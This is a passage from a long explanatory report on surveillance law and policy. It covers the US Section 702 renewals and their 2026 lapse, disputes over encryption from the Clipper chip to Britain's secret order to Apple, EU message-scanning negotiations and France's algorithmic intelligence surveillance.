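Some readers took the nickname as proof of manipulation. A Mother Jones post (2009) said that there would be no programme unless the memo was scary enough, and the ACLU's *Wiretap Report Questions Effectiveness Of Illegal NSA Spying* (2009) said that the White House had politicised the assessments. The evidence for this is mixed. The inspector general of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence found that the later memos drew on properly evaluated intelligence and went through a reasonable process,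 and analysts from those years called the evidence of an al-Qaeda threat overwhelming. That finding does not cover the CIA's earlier memos, for which the White House supplied the conclusion and lawyers sent back weak drafts.

More seriously, the inspectors general reported that the renewal memos concentrated on the current threat and did not routinely assess how useful the programme had been against earlier ones. A real threat was therefore enough to renew the power indefinitely, even though Steven Bradbury, a senior Justice Department lawyer, told investigators that the main reason for frequent renewal was to review the programme's value and the continuing need for it.

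The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the programme's information had some value but "generally played a limited role" in the FBI's counter-terrorism work, and that most leads had no connection to terrorism. The CIA's inspector general could not reach a conclusion about the programme's usefulness because the agency had not tracked what the reports contributed. Hayden disagreed and called the programme an early warning system that had helped to disrupt al-Qaeda operatives, but the cases he cited remain classified.

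### How the programme became law

For its first year and a half, the programme's legality depended on a single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, who argued that Congress could not restrict the president's power to conduct such searches. His supervisor did not know about the work. Lawyers who joined the review in 2003 found that Yoo had misdescribed some of the activities and ignored a section of FISA that dealt with wartime. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify the programme. Gonzales went to Attorney General John Ashcroft's hospital room but failed to get his approval, and the White House renewed the programme without it. Bush agreed to changes only after several senior Justice Department and FBI officials came close to resigning.

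Between July 2004 and January 2007 the government brought the programme under orders from the surveillance court in stages. The judge who first approved the interception of content was more accommodating than the one who considered its renewal in spring 2007, and the administration turned to Congress. Congress passed the Protect America Act, which allowed warrantless collection inside the United States from people reasonably believed to be abroad. Soon after it passed, in August 2007, Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told the *El Paso Times* that because the debate was taking place in public, "some Americans are going to die". The act expired in February 2008, and in July the FISA Amendments Act replaced it with Section 702. The new law also shielded the phone companies from lawsuits over their earlier cooperation.

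In Section 702, Congress gave the programme the legal basis it had lacked, but also authorised broader surveillance than the secret orders had. Bush had publicly defended the interception of messages involving al-Qaeda and its affiliates. Under the new law, the government could target any foreigner abroad if a significant purpose was to obtain foreign intelligence, a category that includes diplomacy and weapons programmes and so extends well beyond the emergency that had produced the programme. The inspectors general noted that this was "even broader authority" to intercept international communications than the part of the programme Bush had acknowledged.

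### How Section 702 works

Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the surveillance court certifications describing the categories of intelligence they want. The court reviews these, along with the rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect. It does not approve individual targets.

Suppose an NSA analyst believes that an engineer in Karachi is working on a banned missile. The analyst records why the engineer appears to be a foreigner outside the United States and why her messages should contain intelligence of a certified kind. The government then directs her American email provider to hand over messages to and from her account. The agency can also collect her messages from internet cables, with help from the companies that run them. A company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to the National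 Public Radio report *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026).

If the engineer's cousin in Chicago writes to her about a wedding, the NSA receives that message as well. Officials call this incidental collection, because the law forbids them to target the cousin, or to target the engineer as a pretext for reading the cousin's mail. But this collection is a predictable result of the programme's design, and the government has never published an estimate of how many Americans it affects. The number of targets the government reported rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 292,000 in 2024.

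Agencies generally keep the messages for five years, and the FBI receives a small part of the collection. An agent there can search it for the cousin's name, phone number or email address. To get the same message from the cousin's own provider, the agent would normally need a warrant based on probable cause. Critics call these "backdoor searches". The intelligence director's transparency reports give the number of search terms associated with Americans that the FBI used, counting each term once:

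| Twelve months to November | FBI search terms for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |

Officials attributed much of the 2021 peak to one investigation, in which agents ran large batches of searches to find possible victims of foreign hackers. Searches later fell after the FBI changed its systems and rules. Agents now had to choose to include Section 702 data, which had been included by default, and needed a lawyer's approval for large batches. These simple changes removed most of the searches, which suggests that many had never been deliberate. The latest figures are probably too low. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general described a filtering tool that agents had used to find messages from people in contact with a target, without recording each use as a search.

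Some of the searches had nothing to do with foreign intelligence. A surveillance court opinion released in May 2023 described improper searches for 133 people arrested during the protests after George Floyd's murder, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Newspapers reported more than 278,000 improper searches in total. A second opinion, released that July, described searches for a US senator and for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief. Most violations seem to have come from carelessness and a poor understanding of the rules.

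### The case for a warrant

In September 2023 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had found almost no benefit in the bulk phone records, came to a very different view of Section 702. All five members thought the programme valuable and wanted Congress to renew it. A majority of three found much less value in the FBI's searches for Americans, and recommended that agents get the surveillance court's approval before reading what those searches returned. The other two thought that this would slow urgent work for too little gain. (The board itself lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Donald Trump removed its Democratic members.)

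The strongest legal support for the majority came from the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident. The FBI arrested him in 2011 as he was on his way to join a militant group in Pakistan, and he learned only after pleading guilty that some of the evidence came from Section 702. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could collect an American's messages incidentally, but that searching the stored messages was a separate act with its own constitutional limits. Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall applied that reasoning in a decision unsealed in January 2025. She held that the FBI's searches for Hasbajrami had required a warrant, and that the convenience of already having the data did not excuse the failure to get one. She still refused to suppress the evidence, because agents had relied in good faith on the rules of the time.

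The ruling comes from one trial judge, leaves room for emergencies and does not bind the surveillance court, which has repeatedly approved rules that let the FBI search without a warrant. But it answers the government's main legal argument, that agents may freely examine whatever they have lawfully collected. The collection is lawful without a warrant because the target is a foreigner abroad, whom the Fourth Amendment does not protect, and that reason does not apply to the American at the other end of the conversation.

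### The renewal of 2024

Congress had renewed Section 702 in 2012 and 2018 with few changes. In December 2023 it failed to agree on reform and attached a four-month extension to the annual defence bill. The following April, the House of Representatives split 212 to 212 on an amendment requiring a warrant for most searches for Americans' communications, and the amendment failed because a tie counts as a defeat under House rules.

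The law that passed, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, wrote much of the FBI's new practice into statute. Agents needed approval from a supervisor or lawyer to search for an American, and in most cases they could no longer search solely for evidence of an ordinary crime. The Act also extended Section 702 for two years, at most half the usual period, which supporters of reform saw as their main gain.

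The same act widened the range of companies the government could order to help. The surveillance court had ruled that one company, which the *New York Times* identified as a data centre operator, fell outside the old definition of an electronic communications service provider. Congress responded by adding to it any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. It exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities, but Senator Ron Wyden warned that the new definition could still cover landlords, office cleaners or anyone who maintains a wireless router.

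The Justice Department promised to use the change only for the type of company that had prompted it. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, pledged to narrow the text later, but his attempt that year did not become law. Nobody has shown that the government broke its promise. But the promise concerns how officials will read the law, and a later administration could read it more broadly.

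### How the law lapsed

With the two years nearly over, Congress was still divided over whether to require a warrant. In spring 2026 it passed a series of short extensions, the last to 12 June. By the end of May, according to McDaniel, it was moving towards a three-year renewal with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement.

Trump then chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte ran the agency that oversees housing finance and was known for using the post to attack people Trump regarded as enemies. Democrats who usually supported the intelligence agencies said they would not renew Section 702 while Pulte was the president's choice. Warner called him "extraordinarily unqualified", and John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, also said the country did not need a "weaponized" intelligence director.

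Both Democrats and some Republicans held up the renewal. On 5 June, Republicans who wanted changes to the law, including Rand Paul, helped defeat a motion to take it up, according to Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026). On 11 June, Trump named a federal prosecutor, Jay Clayton, as his nominee for the permanent post, but said that Pulte would still serve "for a short while". A House vote also failed, and members left Washington. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, noted that Section 702 had never expired before.

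The refusal was unusual because most of the Democrats who changed sides accepted that the foreign threats were real and that the power was useful. They doubted that the people who would hold that power could be trusted, and the administration could not resolve that doubt with more evidence about the threats.

Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed because the law lets the agencies keep working under the court's most recent annual approval until that approval ends. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the end date as 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse. A sunset clause with so long a delay is a weak way to stop a programme, but it gives legislators time to bargain without an immediate loss of intelligence.

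### How dangerous was the lapse?

Michael Mukasey, who was attorney general when Section 702 became law, and Jamil Jaffer, a former national security lawyer in the Bush administration, argued that the lapse was dangerous anyway. In Roll Call's *Turning down the lights on US surveillance authorities* (2026), they pointed to open hostilities with Iran, the war in Ukraine, Chinese pressure on Taiwan and a revived al-Qaeda and Islamic State. They wrote that Section 702 contributes to roughly 60 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing.

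Mukasey and Jaffer's best evidence was the lapse of 2008. Existing orders technically stayed in force then too, but companies became unsure of their legal position, cooperated less and resisted new requests until Congress passed the replacement. They said the government might win in court, but only after months, while a plot can develop in days. They also pointed out, as privacy advocates seldom do, that the expiring statute requires a court order to target an American abroad, which the attorney general could approve alone before 2008. If the agencies turned to overseas collection under presidential orders, they would also face less oversight.

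Elizabeth Goitein, of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, replied that the statute clearly requires companies to keep complying. She told McDaniel that the surveillance court has 30 days to resolve a challenge and would probably need less because it has reviewed the law before. Yahoo fought its orders under the 2007 act for months before it complied, which supports the warning about delay. But Yahoo lost, and a company that refused now would be arguing against that precedent.

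Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, took a position between them that fits the evidence best. He said the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could easily remove. In November, Sledge reported that the agencies were still collecting large amounts of foreign intelligence.

The 60 per cent figure shows that Section 702 contributes to much of what the president reads, but not how many of those articles would have been impossible without it. More importantly, the figure is a good argument for renewal but a poor one against a warrant requirement, because it measures the collection of foreigners' messages, which most reformers want to keep. They object to searches for Americans, and a briefing article about Iranian missiles has little bearing on whether an FBI agent should need a judge's permission to look up someone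 in Ohio.

The stronger arguments against requiring a warrant are that agents often search at the start of an inquiry, when they can't yet show probable cause, and that some of the Americans they look for are victims of hacking or targets of foreign recruitment who need a quick warning. Reformers answer that a warrant rule can exempt emergencies, searches made with the person's consent and some searches to counter malicious software. The workload also looks manageable, since the 5,518 search terms reported for 2024 come to about 15 a day across the whole FBI.

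Internal rules have certainly helped, and supporters can cite the same number to argue that those rules have already solved the problem. However, the officials who run the agencies decide how strictly to enforce the rules, and Pulte's appointment showed how quickly legislators can lose confidence in such officials. A warrant requirement would make the protection depend less on who holds the post.

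The broadest reform proposal is the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which Wyden and the Republican senator Mike Lee introduced in November 2023 with House members of both parties. It would require a warrant to search for Americans' messages, with exceptions of the kind described above. It would also stop agencies from buying information about Americans from commercial data brokers if they would otherwise need a court order to get it. Without this restriction, an agency that lost access to one source could pay for another.

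### AI as a threat and as a search tool

Officials were already using AI to argue for the programme before the 2024 renewal. In 2023 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, warned that China would use AI to make its already very large hacking operations more powerful. He was also telling Congress at the time that Section 702 was one of the bureau's most important sources on foreign hackers. The threat is plausible, and foreign hackers are legitimate targets under the existing law. It also makes speed more important, because faster attacks leave less time to warn victims. But the threat supports a warrant exception for warning victims better than it supports warrantless searches in general.

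Critics of surveillance, by contrast, worry about what AI can do with information the government already has. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance. He argued that AI can automatically, and on a huge scale, assemble scattered and individually harmless records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He was mainly describing records agencies can buy, such as location and browsing histories. The concern is, if anything, greater for Section 702 databases, which hold what people wrote to each other.

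AI could also weaken the existing safeguards. The approval rules, the published counts and the proposed warrant all apply when someone searches for a particular American. At present, an agent who wants to find critics of a policy needs names to search for. With a language model that had access to the same messages, the agent could ask which people in a city had expressed a certain opinion and get their names. Lawyers could disagree about whether that was a search for an American. The FBI's uncounted filtering tool raised a similar question with much simpler software, so a warrant rule written only for names and email addresses might soon miss the most intrusive searches.

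### The push before the new Congress

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January. Several supporters of Section 702 therefore wanted to renew it before then. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching a renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House intelligence committee, explained the hurry by saying that "a very different 702" would emerge if Congress waited until early 2027.

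Advocacy groups urged Congress to keep the renewal out of the defence bill and other must-pass legislation, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (2026). Their objection has merit, because a legislator who wants a warrant requirement would have to vote against military funding to show support for it, and Himes's explanation suggests that the next Congress might well adopt one. Those who favour attaching the renewal to such bills can reply that the outgoing members are still the elected legislature, and that waiting until March would leave little room for another failed vote.

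Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform, and that he would oppose any renewal before January without major changes. As of 20 November, Congress had not renewed the law.

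## Encryption: from the Clipper chip to "going dark"

Section 702 depends on companies that can read or copy what their customers send. End-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and Signal use, removes that ability by scrambling each message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company in between holds nothing that a court or a thief could read. Encryption on a locked phone has a similar effect, because even the manufacturer cannot read the contents without the passcode.

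Officials have treated encryption itself as a threat for more than thirty years, although most people who use it are doing nothing wrong. In most other disputes over surveillance, they describe a group of people as the threat and a technology as the means of finding them.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. AT&T had been preparing to sell a scrambler that the FBI could not break, and officials warned that terrorists and drug dealers would use such products. Clipper used a strong cipher designed by the NSA, but the government would keep a copy of the key to every chip, an arrangement known as key escrow.

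The cryptographer Matt Blaze later described the design in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. Before two chips could communicate, they had to exchange a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the key for that call, encrypted with a second key unique to the chip. The government split each chip's unique key into two halves and gave them to separate agencies. Agents with a wiretap order would read the chip's serial number from the field, collect both halves, decrypt the key for the call and listen.

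Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found the flaw in 1994 and published it as *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The receiving chip could not read the locked key, so it tested the field with a checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the data. The checksum had only 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values. A random block of data therefore had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Blaze had a computer try random blocks on a prototype card at about 38 milliseconds each:

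65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes on average.

The user then had the NSA's strong cipher, and agents who unlocked the field would find nonsense. The delay made the trick impractical for phone calls but not for email or stored files.

NIST (1994), the government's standards agency, replied that key escrow had met its basic objective and was "still the only such technology available today". It also stressed that private buyers could choose whether to use it. That answered the complaint about compulsion but exposed a deeper weakness, since a criminal who knew about the escrowed key could buy a different product. A 1993 FBI briefing paper, which EPIC obtained two years later, had already concluded that escrow would work only if the law required it in all encryption products.

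Blaze's discovery made the front page of the *New York Times*, but the plan was already failing commercially. Foreign customers had no reason to buy equipment whose keys were held by the US government, and anyone could download free encryption software. The government became almost the only customer. It tried several softer versions of escrow before relaxing most export controls on strong encryption in January 2000. The White House had not needed a vote in Congress to launch Clipper, so the audience that mattered most was the prospective buyers, who rejected it.

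### The FBI's "going dark" campaign

Encryption returned as a political issue in September 2014, when Apple announced that it would no longer be able to unlock iPhones running its new software. Google promised similar protection for Android. In October the FBI's director, James Comey, gave a speech called "Going Dark" at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The bureau had used the phrase for several years for the growing number of communications that agents had legal authority to intercept but could not read. Comey wanted Congress to extend a 1994 law that required phone companies to build networks the police could tap. The law did not cover most internet services, and it did not oblige phone companies to decrypt messages when they had no key.

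The phrase "going dark" describes a loss of sight without naming an enemy, so speakers could attach it to whichever crime their audience feared most. Comey's examples were weak. Reporters at *The Intercept* looked into the cases in his speech and found that investigators had solved them with other evidence. When asked for a case in which access to a phone had saved someone from harm, Comey said he had not found one yet.

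By the following summer the administration was unlikely to get a law. In August 2015 Robert Litt, the top lawyer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, wrote to colleagues that the legislative environment was "very hostile today". According to the *Washington Post*, which obtained the email, Litt added that this could change after a terrorist attack or crime in which encryption had demonstrably hindered the police, and saw value in "keeping our options open for such a situation". The email shows that a senior official thought an attack could change what Congress would accept, but it is much weaker evidence of what anyone intended to do about it. In October the administration decided not to seek legislation.

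### The San Bernardino iPhone

On 2 December 2015 a married couple shot dead 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a gunfight with police. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone, which might have contained evidence of accomplices. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses at the passcode. Early in the investigation, the county that owned it had followed an FBI request to reset the password to the phone's online account, which ruled out one way of getting a new backup.

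In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limit on passcode guesses. Apple refused, arguing that the same software could open other phones. Comey told Congress that the bureau could not get into the phone without the company's help. The day before a court hearing in March, the government announced that an outside party had offered a method. It worked, and the Justice Department dropped the case. News outlets reported that agents found nothing of real significance on the phone.

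A March 2018 report by the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that Comey's testimony and the court filings were not false when officials made them. But it found that the FBI unit responsible for the phone had not asked everyone who might have helped. The head of another unit, which specialised in hacking tools, learned of the problem only days before the government went to court, and knew of a contractor that was almost 90 per cent of the way to a solution.

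The report also said that Amy Hess, a senior FBI executive, had become concerned that the chief of the responsible unit did not want a technical solution because he preferred a court ruling against Apple. Colleagues said he was unhappy when the contractor's success ended the case. The inspector general blamed poor communication and did not establish that anyone had concealed a solution. That clears the bureau of lying, but the legal case still looks weak, because the government's own specialists were still looking for an alternative when it told a court that it needed to compel a private company to weaken its product.

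### How many phones?

The next FBI director, Christopher Wray, said repeatedly that in the 2017 financial year the bureau had been unable to open 7,775 devices that it had legal authority to search, more than half of those it tried. In May 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. An internal estimate put it at about 1,200. The FBI explained that it had drawn the total from three databases and counted some phones more than once.

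Wray's number was therefore roughly four to eight times too high. Nothing suggests that the FBI invented it, but officials cited it unchecked for months, in speeches and testimony, as the main evidence for a new law. The bureau promised a corrected total but had not published one a year later. Even 1,200 phones would represent many investigations, so an accurate count would have supported a serious but less alarming argument.

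### What investigators lose

Better evidence came from local prosecutors. In the year after Apple's change, the Manhattan district attorney's office had warrants for 111 iPhones that it could not open, in cases including murder and child sexual abuse. In Baton Rouge in April 2015, someone shot and killed Brittney Mills, who was eight months pregnant, at her front door. Her family thought a diary on her iPhone might help identify the killer, but nobody knew the passcode. Encryption also defeats live wiretaps. The US courts' annual reports listed a handful of such failures in 2014 and several hundred a year by the end of the decade.

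The loss may be greatest in cases of child sexual abuse, because nearly all reports of abuse material come from companies that scan their own services. Meta began to encrypt Messenger chats by default in December 2023. The American clearing house for these reports counted about seven million fewer incidents in 2024 than in 2023. It linked part of the fall to encryption, so the lower count does not mean that offenders sent less material.

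Police have gained other sources over the same period. Phones generate location records and online backups that did not exist in 1993, and agencies have become good at breaking into encrypted networks. The FBI ran its own encrypted phone company, Anom. Its criminal customers sent about 27 million messages before police in several countries arrested more than 800 people in 2021. These methods are a good substitute against organised crime. They are less useful to a small police department with one locked phone, and location records could not replace Mills's diary.

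### Why cryptographers object

*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by fifteen cryptographers and security specialists including Blaze, gives the best account of the technical case against guaranteed access. Such access has to rely on a stored key or a hidden function, and anyone who steals the key or takes over the function gets the same access as the police. Modern messaging apps limit the damage from a theft by frequently discarding old keys, but an access system would have to keep those keys. Once a company can comply with one government's demand, it will also find it harder to refuse demands from others.

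This has already happened with telephone networks. In 2004 and 2005, intruders switched on the wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about a hundred people, including the prime minister.

In 2018 two senior technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed a way to give investigators access to suspects' messages without changing the encryption. A messaging company would silently add an officer to a suspect's conversation as an extra participant. Critics replied that the company would have to deceive users about who was in the chat, and that an intruder in its systems could use the same method. They were right that the proposal moved the weakness rather than removing it, but it narrowed the dispute to whether companies could guard such a function well enough.

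The objection is weaker for phones that police already hold. An unlocking method that worked only with the device in hand would prevent mass remote spying. In 2019 a group of former officials and technologists convened by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, suggested that this was the most promising area for compromise. But someone would still have to protect the method, and border guards and thieves also obtain phones.

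### Salt Typhoon

In autumn 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers working for the Chinese state, a group investigators called Salt Typhoon, had penetrated at least nine US telecommunications companies. The hackers had taken call records covering more than a million people, many of them around Washington, and listened to some calls by political figures. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had also reached the systems for court-ordered wiretaps that the 1994 law required the companies to maintain.

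That December Jeff Greene, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told reporters that "encryption is your friend". Two weeks later the agency advised senior officials and other likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, and gave Signal as an example.

Officials responsible for defending the country's communications had recommended a product that law enforcement officials had spent a decade trying to change. The FBI did not fully abandon its position, however. An official who briefed reporters alongside Greene recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, the bureau's term for systems whose operators can still respond to a court order. Salt Typhoon showed that a capable foreign service will target lawful access systems, and that companies had failed to protect the ones they already had. It did not break an escrow system for encrypted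 messages, because no such system existed.

### Britain's secret order to Apple

A few weeks later Britain tried to preserve access to data that Apple stores online. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to hand over data. The company may not reveal that it has received one. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received such a notice. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to backups, photos and other files. The setting keeps the keys on customers' own devices, so Apple cannot read the files even when it receives a lawful request (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

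Apple withdrew the setting in Britain that month and challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* (2025) announced a parallel case by four claimants, including the civil liberties group Liberty. The government wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025.

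The most effective pressure came from Washington. President Donald Trump compared the demand to something you would hear about in China. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. But in October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, aimed at British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

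The tribunal's judgment of 19 November 2026 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) confirmed that Apple had received a notice. The government had argued that confirmation would damage national security. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges found confirmation would give adversaries no information they could not get elsewhere, and remarked that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew.

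The secrecy had also become hard to defend because foreign officials could learn more about a British surveillance power than the Parliament that had created it. Carmichael and colleagues quote a letter from two members of the US Congress saying that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the American vice-president and attorney general but not to discuss the details further with Congress. Earlier in 2026 Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, had declined to confirm the notice to Parliament.

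After the ruling, a government spokesperson told Martin that terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals must not be able to operate beyond the reach of the law. The spokesperson said that a judge can authorise a search of a suspect's home or car, and that the notice only required Apple to continue providing help it had long given. This argument has some merit, since Apple can still read most iCloud files of customers who never turned the setting on. But a warrant to search one house does not require builders to keep a key to every house. Apple's withdrawal removed a protection from all its British customers, while a careful criminal can still encrypt files with other software before uploading them.

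The judges have not decided whether the notice is lawful and expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Canada's Bill C-22 has raised similar questions about lawful access.

### Europe's plan to scan messages

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a different approach, a draft regulation on child sexual abuse that would have let authorities order companies to search private messages, including encrypted ones. This would have required client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks a picture or message before the app encrypts it. The encryption stays intact, but the sender can no longer assume that only the recipient will see the contents. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament rejected this part of the plan, and that after years of negotiation the member states did too.

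The remaining dispute is about voluntary scanning. A temporary law that allowed companies to search unencrypted messages without an order expired on 3 April 2026. Talks on extending it had failed the month before because, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026), members of the Parliament insisted on changing its scope.

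In July the member states tried again. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) records 314 votes to reject their text and 276 to keep it. Rejection at that stage required an absolute majority of 360, so the text survived, but the Parliament amended it. The new law, printed in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" matter because client-side scanning examines a message before encryption. The member states accepted the change, and the law runs until April 2028.

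Since 2022, supporters of wider scanning have also pointed to AI-generated abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse imagery, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. When police in 19 countries acted against a group distributing AI-generated images in February 2025, Europol, the EU's police agency, presented the Commission's regulation as a response to "this new situation". The Commission had proposed it before such image generators were widely available.

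The harm is serious, as offenders often make this material from pictures of real children. The usual method of detection compares each picture's digital fingerprint with a database of confirmed abuse images, so it misses newly generated ones. To find those, companies would have to use AI classifiers that estimate whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse, and these make more mistakes. As with Total Information Awareness, the targets are so rare that most alarms would be false. If a service carries 100 million pictures a day, 1,000 of them abusive, a classifier that is right about 99.9 per cent of both the abusive and the innocent pictures would catch 999 abusive pictures and flag about 100,000 innocent ones. The temporary law requires a person to confirm new material before a company reports it, so employees would have to look through those private pictures every day.

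AI-generated child abuse imagery is a good reason to prosecute the people who make it and to stop image generators from producing it. It is a much weaker reason to scan everyone's messages, especially encrypted ones, because scanning could produce many uncertain reports and slow efforts to find children who are being abused now.

Negotiators are still arguing over how far permanent rules should go. A German diplomatic cable of 18 November, summarised in anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), records that at least nine governments want companies to be able to search for known and new abuse images and for grooming, in which adults try to win children's trust to abuse them. The Parliament wants searches only for known material, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. Spain's representative cited more than 1,000 abuse videos that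 campaigners had found on TikTok in support of the governments' case. Those videos show that companies miss material they could already examine, which supports better scanning of open platforms but has little bearing on private chats.

Until late November the two sides had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. Then a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the member states' negotiations, removed the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported on 2 December that the German Bar Association had warned this could permit client-side scanning. Nearly 600 security and privacy researchers had by then signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a post by a former member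 of the Parliament who campaigns against the plan. The negotiators are due to meet again on 8 December.

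## France: surveillance algorithms introduced as experiments

France introduced two forms of automated surveillance as experiments with expiry dates. Since 2015 the law has let intelligence agencies use software to search communications metadata for patterns that may indicate terrorism. This metadata records who contacted whom, when and from where, which end-to-end encryption usually does not hide. The power became permanent in 2021. In 2023 Parliament authorised the second form for the Paris Olympics, allowing AI software to check live camera footage for events such as intrusions and dangerously dense crowds. This power has reappeared in three bills since the Games.

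### From metadata to a name

The government was already preparing an intelligence bill when gunmen killed 17 people in the Paris region in January 2015, most of them at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and a kosher supermarket. After the attacks, the government sped up the bill, which became law that July. The law authorised algorithms intended to find people the agencies had never heard of, whereas most surveillance starts with a suspect.

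The search criteria are secret, so this example is invented. Suppose an agency notices that members of a terrorist network activate a new phone, contact a particular server and switch off within the hour. It designs an algorithm to look for that sequence. The CNCTR, an independent commission that oversees intelligence surveillance, examines the design and advises the prime minister, who decides whether to authorise the algorithm. If the prime minister authorises it against the commission's advice, the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, must rule before the algorithm can run.

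The Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), a committee of deputies and senators with access to classified material, described the next steps. A service under the prime minister holds the metadata, and the agencies cannot see it. Data that match nothing are destroyed at once. A match produces an alert with no name attached. The agency then needs a further authorisation to identify the person, and another to tap that person's phone.

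Officials insist that this is not mass surveillance. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 94* (2025) records Vincent Mazauric, the CNCTR's president, telling deputies that an algorithm examines a defined group of people, not the whole population. The parliamentary delegation added that the system builds no lasting database. This does distinguish the system from the American phone records programme, which kept call records in bulk for analysts to search later.

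However, to find unknown suspects, software has to examine the data of people who are not under suspicion. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice, ruling on the same French law, found that this kind of analysis applies generally and indiscriminately to users of communications networks. The court allowed it only against a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, note that the court later required "sufficiently concrete circumstances" before a state could rely on such a threat to keep everyone's communications data.

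### A new reason for each extension

Since the original law, ministers or members of Parliament have proposed prolonging or widening the power six times:

| Year | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Trial against terrorism until the end of 2018 | The terrorist threat after the January attacks |
| 2017 | Trial extended to the end of 2020 | Continuing terrorist threat as a two-year state of emergency ended |
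| 2020 | Trial extended to the end of 2021 | The pandemic had delayed a full debate |
| 2021 | Power made permanent and extended to web addresses | Attackers unknown to the agencies |
| 2024 | Foreign interference and threats to national defence added, on trial until July 2028 | Foreign interference |
| 2025 | Organised crime added, then struck down | Drug trafficking |
| 2026 | Bill to restore some web addresses | Terrorist propaganda and cyberattacks |

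Ministers presented the 2021 bill five days after a man stabbed a police employee to death at Rambouillet, near Paris. The attack made the bill easier to defend but did not cause it, since the trial was due to expire that year. The agencies had also been arguing since 2020 that the algorithms had produced limited results partly because they could analyse too little data.

Web addresses reveal more than most metadata. The first part shows which site someone visited, and the rest may show what they read there, such as a page about a particular illness. When Parliament widened the power again in 2024, the parliamentary delegation described foreign interference as an "omnipresent and lasting threat", according to Prabu and Wisniak. A lasting threat supports renewing the power repeatedly rather than keeping it temporary.

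The CNCTR, which oversees the algorithms, supported the 2025 attempt to add organised crime. Mazauric told deputies that the CNCTR had argued since its report for 2023 that organised crime was becoming a threat to French institutions and was no longer just banditry.

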